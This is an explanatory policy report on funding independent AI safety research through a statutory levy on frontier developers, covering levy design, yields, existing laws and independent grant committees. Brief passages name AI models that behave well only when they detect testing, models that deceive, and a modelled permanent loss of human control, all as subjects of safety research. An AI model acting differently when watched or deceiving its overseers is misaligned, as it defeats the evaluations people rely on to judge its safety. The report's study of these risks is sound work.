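# Statutory ring-fenced funding for independent AI safety research

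## What the proposal is and who pays for AI safety research now

Statutory ring-fenced funding for AI safety research is a proposal to require AI companies by law to pay for independent work on the dangers of AI. *AI safety research* means work to understand, measure and reduce the harm AI systems can cause, from criminal misuse to loss of human control. AI companies, donors and a few government institutes now fund this research, and each largely decides for itself how much to give.

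In a simple version of the scheme, with invented figures, a law charges every *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) 0.1 percent of its yearly revenue, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion pays $20 million. The money goes to a *fund administrator*, which holds it and pays researchers, and which the law forbids to spend it on anything but AI safety. An *allocation committee*, an independent panel whose members the developers cannot appoint or dismiss, reads the applications. It gives $2 million to a university group to study whether AI models behave better when they detect that someone is testing them. The developer that paid the $20 million cannot choose the group, veto the grant or withhold the results.

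*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design close to this example. The law would require AI companies to pay in advance into a pooled fund. Neither the companies nor their assessors would have a part in governing the fund's administrator, and a committee would assign the work. An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set safety criteria. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that do evaluations, which such a fund would pay for, so they have a possible conflict of interest. An important difference from the example is that the fund would mainly buy tests of particular AI systems, with research second.

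### Research and evaluation

*Evaluation* means testing a particular AI system for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the version, use and setting that the assessor examined. Suppose an IVO finds that version 4 of a tutoring program does not give pupils dangerous advice. That finding is useful to the schools that buy version 4 and to the regulator responsible for it, but it is weak evidence about version 5 and no evidence about another company's tutoring program.

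If the university group in the example finds a reliable way to tell when a model is behaving well only because it is being tested, every developer, regulator and assessor in the world can use the method. Economists call such a result a *public good*, like street lighting, because it is hard to stop anyone from using it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. A company that pays for a public good bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to buy less of it than everyone together would want.

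The part of the benefit that goes to others is an *externality*, an effect on people who had no part in the decision. Factory smoke is a harmful externality. When research benefits people or firms that did not pay for it, the externality is helpful, and economists call it a *spillover*. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel's proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies this idea to AI, arguing that safety research serves the public but does not necessarily earn the developer anything. Some safety research does earn the developer money. A developer that learns how to stop its model leaking customers' data will sell more of the model, so no law is needed to make it do that research.

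The line between the two kinds of work is not perfectly clear. A published evaluation also benefits rival developers and buyers who did not pay for it, and a safety method that a developer keeps secret is not a public good. (Haykel's scheme would reward only developers that publish their findings, with redactions for security.) But the distinction is clear enough to decide how one might charge for the work. The obvious payer for an evaluation is the company whose product is being examined, and the charge can be part of the cost of selling the product. American drug companies have paid on this basis since 1992, when the Prescription Drug User Fee Act made them fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials. General research on how to detect deception in AI models has no such product to attach a charge to.

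Much of the current legislation concerns evaluation only. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly third-party audits from 2028. California followed in September with a system for designating IVOs, though it obliges no company to use one. A federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would have licensed IVOs assess large developers every six months. Kalkar and colleagues go further than these, but not very far. They divide their fund into five accounts:

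- paid evaluations;
- a reserve for repeat tests and incidents;
- shared methods and new entrants;
- public reporting;
- administration.

Of the five accounts, only the one for shared methods and new entrants would make open grants, which would fund reusable methods and training. The proposal sets no percentage for any account. Four of the institutions it uses as models also pay mainly for things other than open research, namely oversight, reviews, appeals or workplace safety. The exception is the Health Effects Institute, which studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry.

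Assessors do not yet have all the methods they need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of confidence that an audit of an AI company could provide. At the top level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they ask philanthropists, governments and developers to fund a separate research programme to make them so. Kalkar and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the methods, since they want IVOs to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. A fund that paid only for evaluations would sometimes be paying for tests that nobody yet knows how to do well.

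### Levies, taxes and the problem of additional money

A *tax* goes into the government's general revenue, and a company that pays it has no say in whether it funds a hospital or a warship. A *fee* buys a particular service. Inventors, for example, pay the US Patent and Trademark Office to examine their applications, and the House Appropriations Committee (2026) puts the office's budget for fiscal 2027 at $5.16 billion, all of it from such fees. A *statutory levy* is a payment that a law requires from a defined group of firms for a stated purpose, whether or not a given firm wants anything in return. Public companies in the United States pay one to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. This levy is officially called an "accounting support fee", although it isn't a fee in the sense used here.

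The *levy base* is the quantity used to calculate the levy. It was revenue in the opening example, but it could also be capital spending, computing power or tokens (the small units of text that AI models process and that developers often bill for). Kalkar and colleagues' design would base the charge on how much evaluation work a company's models are likely to cause, which makes it closer to a fee.

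*Ring-fencing*, also known as earmarking or hypothecation, is a legal rule that money may go only to a named purpose. If a ring-fenced safety fund has £3 million left over when the financial year ends in March, that money stays in the fund. Ordinary public budgets can be reallocated. In its October research plans, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) reserves the freedom to take money from programmes that underspend and to reduce investment that does not deliver. This is a sensible way to manage a large budget, but it means a safety programme within that budget has no guaranteed share.

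Protecting the money does not ensure that it achieves anything. *Additionality* is the extent to which a fund pays for research that would not have happened without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and supports outside research, applied this idea to its Challenge Fund. DSIT (2025) announced that the fund would prioritise projects that "would not be realised without this support". Applicants have an incentive to say this about their projects, and the administrator can rarely check.

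The opposite of additionality is *crowding out*, the fall in other spending that a new fund causes. For example, a developer that spends $40 million a year on its own safety team might pay a $10 million levy and cut the team's budget by the same amount. Even if the fund spends that $10 million on excellent research, total spending on safety does not rise.

A *maintenance of effort* rule is meant to prevent this by requiring a payer or recipient to keep up its earlier spending. Haykel attaches one to a proposed tax credit, under which a developer qualifies only if it spends more on safety than it did the previous year. The rule is weaker than it looks because the relief is calculated on all of that spending. In Haykel's example, a developer spends $40 million and receives 25 percent of it, or $10 million, in relief. If the developer had spent $39 million the year before, it would still qualify,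 and the public would be granting $10 million in relief in return for $1 million of new research. A stricter rule would calculate the relief on the increase alone.

### Who pays now

Developers pay for safety research primarily through their own staff and computers. They have the money, the expertise and the closest access to the newest models, which is why Haykel wants to subsidise the work there. Most of their spending on it is undisclosed. Brundage and colleagues write that many frontier developers invest substantially in safety and security, while Haykel writes that developers put substantially more into making their models capable and saleable. Both statements may be true, but neither includes a total. One of the few public figures comes from OpenAI, which promised in 2023 to give 20 percent of its computing budget to a new safety team and dissolved the team in less than a year.

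Even if developers disclosed all their spending, their safety budgets would be hard to compare, because they could define safety research differently. Haykel's list of qualifying research has eight headings, including data privacy, fairness, collaboration between people and AI, and keeping AI systems in line with human values. A developer that used the whole list would report a much larger safety budget than one that counted only research on loss of control, even if both did the same research.

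Some company money goes to outside assessors. Kalkar and colleagues write that a developer may either agree to let an assessor in or commission the assessment and pay for it. In the second case, called the *auditee-pays model*, the company chooses and pays its own assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The sums are no easier to find than those for internal teams because, as Brundage and colleagues note, access to non-public information usually depends on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The market is growing. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, and Anthropic then joined with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

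Philanthropy supports non-profit laboratories, university groups and individual researchers. Foundations tend to announce grants one at a time and under their own categories, so any total for the field depends heavily on what the person counting includes. A foundation can also change its priorities and stop funding its grantees, without owing them an explanation or another year's money.

Government institutes are the only source with published budgets, and press accounts of those budgets need some correction. A Bloomberg column that Mint carried in September 2026 credits AISI with £240 million from the British government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. DSIT's plans give AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The £240 million is the total of those four £60 million budgets. It first appeared as a lump sum in the government's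 June 2025 spending review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported.

AISI's budget for the current year is £60 million, 9 percent less than the year before. DSIT says this is enough to maintain current operations but asks readers to treat all the figures in its plans as a guide. A flat £60 million will buy a little less every year that prices rise. The four-year total is about 0.4 percent of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the same period. AISI's Challenge Fund had £5 million for grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the full amount, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

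The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Bloomberg column puts its budget at $10 million a year, which matches the official record. In a letter to the leaders of the appropriations committees, US House members (2026) state that Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. The congressional statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, sets the $55 million as a minimum and the $10 million as a maximum. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

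The sum may rise. The House Appropriations Committee proposed up to $15 million for fiscal 2027, part of which would have to go to a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips. In the same report, the committee proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by $547 million. A separate bill would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing that the need was nearer $100 million. He had already offered and withdrawn an amendment for that amount.

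Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratio looks too low. At about $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £60 million is $78 million, nearly eight times CAISI's $10 million. Dividing the pounds by the dollars without converting them gives a ratio of roughly six. If the US total includes all $55 million of NIST's AI work, AISI's funding is less than 1.5 times as large. Not all of that work concerns safety, so the true ratio is somewhere in between, probably closer to the higher figure.

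These budgets are hard to compare directly with the industry's income because privately held developers do not have to publish audited accounts. Their revenue tends to become public as a run rate, an unaudited figure that multiplies a recent month's sales by twelve. Figures for a year's capital spending are plans until the year is over. The yield of a levy can still be calculated for a given level of revenue. At the 0.1 percent rate in the opening example, $10 billion of revenue would yield $10 million, the whole of CAISI's budget, and $78 billion would match AISI's. A very low rate would therefore raise a sum on the scale of today's public institutes, so the case for or against a levy has to depend on something other than whether the industry can afford it.

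There are three positions on who should pay. Supporters of a statutory levy want the law to set the payment and an independent committee to spend it. Others would leave funding to developers and donors, through company budgets, voluntary pledges and jointly financed funds. A third group wants governments to pay from general taxation, as Britain does with AISI, and to answer to voters for the amount. They disagree on four questions. Do customers, insurers and the fear of scandal already give AI companies enough reason to pay for safety work, in a market where many users buy the product directly, unlike users of an advertising-funded website? Do funders influence what research finds, and does placing a committee between them and the researchers prevent that? Do funds created by statute keep their money and independence once a government is short of cash or dislikes the results? Would the money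 produce useful research that would not otherwise be done, or would it mostly replace what developers, donors and governments already spend?

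## The case for a statutory levy, and how it would be charged

Supporters of a statutory levy first argue that frontier developers create the danger. A developer chooses to train and release a model and earns the income from it, while people who never dealt with the company may suffer if a criminal misuses the model or nobody can control it. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that developers, not their users, should pay for checking the products.

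Kalkar and colleagues also rely on a 1983 argument by the economist Steven Shavell that firms engaged in risky activities know more about the risk than outsiders do, but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing it. They think compulsory payment solves both problems, but by itself it helps only with the underspending, because a developer can pay its bill in full and still refuse to show an outside researcher how it trained a model. A levy therefore needs a separate rule on access. They propose one for evaluations, under which the assessor states what it needs to see and an arbitrator settles any dispute.

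A developer might accept the case for funding safety research and still wait for its rivals to pay. Much of this research is a public good, so a company that funds none of it can use a competitor's results and spend the savings on a faster model. A law that charges every large developer at the same rate removes that advantage. Developers should pay into a fund but have no say in who receives the money, because an assessor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

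The argument for a levy is more convincing for evaluation than for general research, because governments, other industries and the public also benefit from general research and could reasonably be asked to share its cost. A levy on revenue is also a crude way to charge for risk, since two developers with equal sales would pay the same even if one were careful and the other reckless. It would raise money for safety without giving either a reason to be safer.

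### The proposed evaluation fee

Kalkar and colleagues model their "evaluation fee" on two American charges introduced in the previous section, the accounting support fee and the drug-review fee. They would place developers in workload bands reflecting material changes to the models, the access assessors need and the difficulty of the tests, but they do not propose a rate. The statute would have to specify what happens to unused money, who gets refunds and what the fund does if a payer goes bankrupt. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the accounting board. Companies that only use AI would eventually contribute too.

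Neither precedent fits AI exactly. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, which gives the company a strong reason to pay for the review. No American regulator has to approve an AI model before its release, so an AI levy would need penalties of its own. Thousands of public companies share the accounting fee, and no single company contributes much of the total. A levy on frontier developers might have half a dozen payers, so a bad year or a merger could remove a large part of the fund's income.

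The workload bands also cannot set a price for general research, so a fund that pays for it needs some other levy base.

### Choosing what to charge

Companies are usually taxed on profit, but a levy on profit would raise nothing from several of the companies that supporters most want to charge. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. His alternatives include taxes on AI revenue, tokens, chips and data centres. AI companies and their business customers would pay a tax on revenue or tokens, while data centre operators and chip importers would pay one on chips.

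| Levy base | Ease of measurement | How a company could avoid it | Burden on small firms | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Easy for listed companies, harder for private ones | Bundle AI with other products | Light, because the charge grows with sales | Adds a little to the cost of each sale |
| Capital spending | Listed companies report it, but mixed with offices and warehouses | Rent computers | Light for firms that rent, unless the owner raises the rent | Adds slowly to the price of computing |
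| Tokens | Developers count them for billing, but split text in different ways | Put more text into each token | Heavy for sellers of cheap models | Adds directly to the cost of each use |
| Chips | Easy, because there are few sellers | Buy and run the chips abroad | Falls on every buyer, including universities | Adds to the price of computing for all purposes |
| Training compute | Mostly depends on developers' own records | Move computing from training to use | None below a high threshold | Adds nothing to the cost of one more use |

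Revenue is probably the best single base for charging a pure AI company, but it works less well for Google and Meta, which train frontier models but earn most of their money from advertising. A levy on all their revenue would fall mainly on a business that has little to do with frontier AI. Limiting the levy to AI revenue would mean deciding how much of the income from a search page to attribute to the AI-written answer at the top. A developer that gives its model away earns no revenue from it, although the model may be as dangerous as one that customers pay for.

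Training compute is more closely tied to the risks that worry safety researchers. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* favours a tax on training that rises faster than model size, because the largest training runs carry the most danger. Such a tax would act as a deterrent as well as raise money, and these aims conflict because the safety fund loses its income if companies decide not to train very large models.

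The base can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on the computing power used for "pre-training", the first and once the dominant stage of building a language model. Developers now get more of their improvements from later training by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and from letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold, but it leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer.

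### Why a charge per token raises prices

Suppose a developer sells tokens at $10 per million, and the law charges it 10 cents for every million sold. If the developer passes on the whole charge, a customer who buys 2 billion tokens a month would pay $200 more on a $20,000 bill, and might use the model a little less. If competition then drives the price down to $1 per million, the same 10 cents becomes 10 percent of the price. If prices kept falling, the charge would take a larger share each year unless the legislature kept lowering it.

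With a lump-sum levy of $20 million a year, by contrast, a developer owes nothing more when it sells another million tokens. A company that sells a quantity q at price p, with a cost of c per unit, makes a profit of (p − c)q − F after a lump sum F. Changing the price does not change F, so the most profitable price is the same as before the levy. A charge of t per unit makes the profit (p − c − t)q, which is the same as raising the cost per unit by t, so the most profitable price goes up.

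A lump sum charges a small company as much as a large one. A developer that makes $15 million a year would leave the market rather than pay $20 million. A charge on each training run partly avoids this problem, because only companies that train very large models owe it. It also has little effect on the price of using the finished model, because the developer pays the charge before it sells any tokens.

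Some economists object to any tax on computing. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht argues that a compute tax is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, though he grants that it might suit someone who simply wants less AI. In a 2026 reply, *compute tax*, the blogger Bayesian Investor agrees that the tax would be bad if the alarm about AI is misplaced, but expects the cost of an inefficient tax to be small compared with the risks. Both discuss a much larger tax than a safety levy. The reply proposes it as temporary funding for welfare payments if AI suddenly puts many people out of work.

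A tax does less harm per dollar raised when its rate is low. Economists measure this harm by the value lost from the purchases the tax prevents. By a standard approximation, the loss per dollar raised is half the tax rate multiplied by the responsiveness of demand. If a 1 percent price increase reduces use by 1 percent, a 30 percent tax wastes about 15 cents for each dollar it raises. A 1 percent levy wastes about 0.5 cents, and a 0.1 percent levy about 0.05 cents.

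The approximation assumes that the price is close to the cost of serving one more customer. But AI developers have to charge more than that to recover the high cost of training, so each lost sale also loses that margin. Lowering the rate does not reduce this part of the loss per dollar raised. This is a good reason to charge for training rather than tokens, but hardly a reason to reject a levy of 0.1 percent.

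### What different rates would raise

The revenue figures available for a worked example are uncertain. Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single source for its end-of-July figure. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and six weeks earlier the Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) reported just over $40 billion. The table below uses both figures for OpenAI. The capital spending figure is the total that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026, from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

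| Rate and base | Amount charged | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of revenue, OpenAI at $70 billion | $135 billion | $135 million |
| 0.1% of revenue, OpenAI at $40 billion | $105 billion | $105 million |
| 1% of revenue, OpenAI at $70 billion | $135 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 1% of revenue, OpenAI at $40 billion | $105 billion | $1.05 billion |
| 0.05% of planned capital spending | $725 billion | $362.5 million |

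The revenue yields overstate what a levy based on the previous year's accounts would raise. They are based on run rates, and these companies are growing so fast that their actual sales over the past year were much lower. OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was a little over $20 billion, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). A 0.1 percent levy on its 2025 revenue would therefore raise $20 million at most, compared with $70 million on the latest run rate. The capital spending figure is also uncertain because it consists of planned spending and includes some of Amazon's spending on warehouses.

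The choice of base also determines which companies pay. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay a levy on revenue, while a levy on capital spending would fall on the four companies that own most of the data centres. Amazon later raised its spending plan for the year to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026), so it would owe $110 million under the capital spending levy. A developer that rents all its computers would owe nothing directly under that levy. If the levy is meant to charge the company creating the risk, capital spending is the wrong base, even though it is convenient.

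A threshold can protect small developers, but it would be better to exempt every developer's revenue up to the threshold than to exempt only developers below it. Suppose the rate is 1 percent and the threshold is $500 million. If the law exempted only developers with revenue of $500 million or less, one that grew from $499 million to $501 million would suddenly owe $5.01 million, more than twice its extra revenue. If the law exempted the first $500 million for everyone, the same developer would owe 1 percent of $1 million, or $10,000. Giving OpenAI and Anthropic this allowance would reduce the yield by less than 1 percent, from $1.35 billion to $1.34 billion.

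Even the lowest revenue levy would raise a large sum relative to the size of the present field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. At an assumed $400,000 a person, 300 people would cost $120 million a year, which a 0.1 percent levy on the higher revenue figure would cover. This supports Brundage and colleagues' remark that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. They do not recommend a levy over alternatives such as payment by insurers or business customers, because they find little evidence about how well any of these options works.

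### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, instead starts from the danger and asks how much it is worth spending to reduce it, using the methods governments apply to road safety and pollution. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

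It would not make sense to spend $100,000 a person on research that achieves nothing, so his model multiplies three quantities:

- the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent;
- the size of the risk;
- the value of a life, measured in years of consumption.

Cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180 give a product of 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8 percent of output. When Jones solves the full model with his main assumptions, the best level is 15.8 percent a year for ten years. Both figures count only people alive today.

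Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in his main case, the best level would also be zero. Nobody has measured this effectiveness, and Jones has no data from which to estimate it. His main case assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the risk that money can remove. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones saying that he cannot name the exact right amount.

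The results support spending more on safety than anyone does now, but they do not show that a levy is the way to raise the money. One percent of American output is roughly $290 billion a year, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic on the higher figures above. No levy on developers could raise that much, so following Jones's numbers literally would require general taxation as well. Jones does believe that the market will get the amount wrong, because AI companies' actions have such large effects on others. He ends by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, to fund safety research.

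### A levy paid in computing power

Safety researchers need computing power as well as money, and some proposals would make developers set some computing power aside for safety research. Gan (2026) models such a rule for a single company in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The company initially uses 50 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. When a regulator requires more safety research, the extra computing power has to come from the other two uses.

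The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, in which AI advances from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the best human experts. Each month carries some chance of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The chance rises as AI becomes more capable and falls as safety research accumulates. The regulator tries to minimize the total risk within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received in the period, and no advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

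If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers' share, that share falls from 45 percent to about 35 percent, the share for safety rises from 5 percent to almost 15 percent, and capability research does not slow down. Customers lose more than a fifth of their computing power but only 11.5 percent of its value, because Gan assumes that they give up the least valuable uses first.

If the computing power comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. The company also spends longer at each dangerous level, but on balance a unit of computing power taken from capability research reduces the risk by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. The disadvantage is that customers wait longer for the best models and for the computing power that becomes free when the capability research is finished.

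The best source of computing power for safety therefore depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use. Gan puts the dividing line at a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period. If customers could use all of it, their share would rise to 95 percent, they would lose a great deal from delay, and they should supply the computing power for safety. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45 percent, and capability research should give up some of its share too.

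The answer also depends on the 50 percent starting share, which may be too low. Gan reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The answer changes when capability research takes more than about 64 percent, so on those accounts capability research would be the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it released.

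When customers supply the computing power and the company does more of the safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting chance is lower. These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, and Gan chose 25 percent as a lower case. He also set the usefulness of safety research to match a judgement in the same example, which he takes to mean that a 12-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent.

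Gan adds up the monthly dangers into a total hazard H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In one case the policy lowers that chance from 75 to 51 percent, which means H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. In the other it lowers the chance from 25 to 14 percent, and H falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The policy cuts the hazard by nearly half in both cases because of the assumption about how useful safety research is. If the research is less useful than assumed, the hazard would fall by a smaller proportion from any starting point.

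The model is most useful for showing that any such rule takes computing power away from somebody, and that who should lose it depends on the developer's business. It has no prices, so a legislature cannot use it to set the rate of a levy. Such a rule also leaves the safety research inside the company, where outsiders cannot choose the questions. A regulator could measure how much computing power each project uses, but would find it harder to tell whether a project is safety research. A developer that had to reach 15 percent could relabel some of its capability work as safety research.

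### What existing laws charge

New York has already enacted a compulsory payment for frontier developers. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, charges developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act, most of which will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The provision does not specify the levy base, the quantity that determines each developer's share. The Act prohibits developers that do not pay from operating a frontier model in New York.

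The charge covers only the office's work, which will be to collect developers' safety reports and reports of serious incidents, so none of the money goes to safety research. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers qualified, each would owe $2 million under an equal split. The charge is still a useful precedent because it shows that a legislature can identify frontier developers, bill them and make payment a condition of doing business.

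Whether New York's law will survive is uncertain. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT notes that a presidential order tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The firm considers New York's law a prime target. The penalties it lists include $1,000 a day for failing to file the required disclosure, which is trivial for a company of this size, so the real sanction is the ban on operating without payment.

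The other laws mostly create demand for evaluation and do not raise money for research. Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors who are financially independent of the developer. Somebody must pay them, but paying for an audit is different from paying into a research fund. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, still a bill, would have CAISI develop standards and methods for evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of these two measures and California's SB 813 mentions no levy or research fund in any of them. But the comparison is mainly about who assesses and what they assess, so the measures could still include smaller charges, such as registration fees, that it doesn't mention.

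### Competitiveness, relocation and new companies

The most common objection to charging developers is that foreign rivals would not have to pay. At 0.1 percent, OpenAI would owe $70 million on the higher revenue figure, which is unlikely to affect its ability to compete. At 1 percent it would owe $700 million, and a company without profits would have to raise that money from investors or cut other spending. The effect on competition also depends on which sales count. If the levy applies to sales in the United States, a Chinese developer pays the same rate there as an American one. If it applies to worldwide sales, the American company also pays on its sales in Europe and Asia, while its Chinese rival does not. Charging only U.S. sales is fairer to American companies but raises less money.

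The levy would be small compared with what governments already give data centre owners. Ramzanali cites an estimate by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received about $68 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The $362.5 million levy on their capital spending would equal about 0.5 percent of that.

Companies might also move to escape the levy. This is a serious problem if the charge depends on where a company has its offices or computers, and a minor one if it depends on where the customers are. New York's law covers any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so moving the head office to Texas would not take a company outside it. Data centres are easier to place elsewhere, but companies that choose sites for tax reasons will care far more about sales tax exemptions than about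 a low levy. A 0.05 percent levy on a $10 billion data centre is $5 million, whereas an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax on the same spending could be worth up to $600 million.

A levy is harder to apply to open models. A foreign developer can publish a model for anyone to download, and thousands of American companies can run it without paying the developer. The developer then has no American revenue to charge. A levy on chips or cloud computing would reach the companies that run the model, but they did not create it, and they would also pay the levy on every other use of their computers.

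The last objection is that a levy protects the largest developers by making it harder for new ones to compete. Brundage and colleagues raise a similar worry about audits, which they think might lead small start-ups to abandon products. An allowance of $500 million largely answers this objection for the levy, since a start-up with revenue below that level would pay nothing and would only have to report its revenue. But the allowance also exempts a newcomer that has raised billions from investors, trained a frontier model and sold very little. Such a company may create as much risk as its established rivals, and under New York's rules it would owe nothing. A legislature could close this gap by adding a charge on each very large training run, though this would bill some companies before they have any income.

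## The independent committee and the conditions on its grants

A developer that must pay a levy can still influence the research if it helps to choose the researchers, limits what they may examine or has a say in what they publish. Two models show how a fund could prevent this. One is the design by Kalkar and colleagues for paying evaluators. The other is the Health Effects Institute, an air pollution research body that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers have funded since 1980.

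### From the fund to an evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues divide the work among three bodies. One licenses evaluators and inspects the quality of their work, a fund administrator collects the levy and pays the evaluators, and an allocation committee oversees who gets which job. A single body with all these powers could ruin an evaluator that displeased it by taking away both its licence and its income. The separation is incomplete, because Kalkar and colleagues would house the administrator inside the licensing body for efficiency. The administrator would have its own governors, but a shared chief executive or shared staff could easily undo its independence.

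Members of the allocation committee would serve fixed terms, disclose their conflicts of interest and recuse themselves from decisions where they have a conflict. Developers, evaluators and suppliers could give technical advice on a call for bids but could not vote on the awards.

Evaluators bid by submitting the plan they intend to follow. The administrator rejects bids that fall short on method, security, expertise or staffing, then compares the rest on price, so an evaluator cannot win by offering a cheap but inadequate test. The developer can object to the chosen evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but cannot pick the replacement.

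The five accounts have different safeguards:

| Account | What it pays for | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Evaluations of particular AI systems | The budget follows the expertise and monitoring each job needs |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, retests after repairs and responses to incidents | Neither the payers nor the original evaluator can veto the work |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable methods, training, tests of evaluators' skill and better access to information | Grant reviewing stays separate from licensing and contracting |
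| Public reporting | Reports on patterns across many evaluations | The reports combine results and do not identify companies |
| Administration and oversight | Security, appeals, audits and performance reviews | An independent auditor checks the accounts every year and the results are public |

Without fixed shares, spending on evaluations from the first account would probably reduce the money left for research grants in the third. Kalkar and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers release a new model about every two months. Each finding covers only one version, so each developer could create about six rounds of evaluation a year. Evaluating a model that is about to go on sale is urgent, while a research grant can wait until next year. A legislature that wants the fund to support research should reserve a minimum share for it.

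The administrator pays in instalments, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data, when it hands over its evidence and when it submits its final assessment. The administrator never needs to see the findings, so it cannot reward the ones it likes. This works for an evaluation with a clear end, but a committee considering a second research grant to the same group needs to know whether the first grant produced good work. The Health Effects Institute leaves that judgement to people who had no part in awarding the grant.

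### The Health Effects Institute's two committees

The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must both accept the Health Effects Institute's Board of Directors. The Board then appoints two expert committees without asking the sponsors, according to slides from the institute.

The Health Effects Institute's Research Committee decides what to study and who should study it. According to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, the committee consults sponsors and others about priorities, then issues a public call for applications. A temporary panel of experts judges the scientific quality of the applications, the committee chooses which to fund, and the Board gives final approval. The committee monitors each study through progress reports and site visits, but its role ends when the researcher submits a final report.

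The Review Committee then writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. Its members have had no part in selecting or supervising the study. The institute publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge, whether the findings are positive or negative.

This separation matters because the people who chose a study have a reason to believe it went well. If it failed, they would have to admit they had wasted the money. A single committee could also fund researchers who shared its views and then certify their conclusions.

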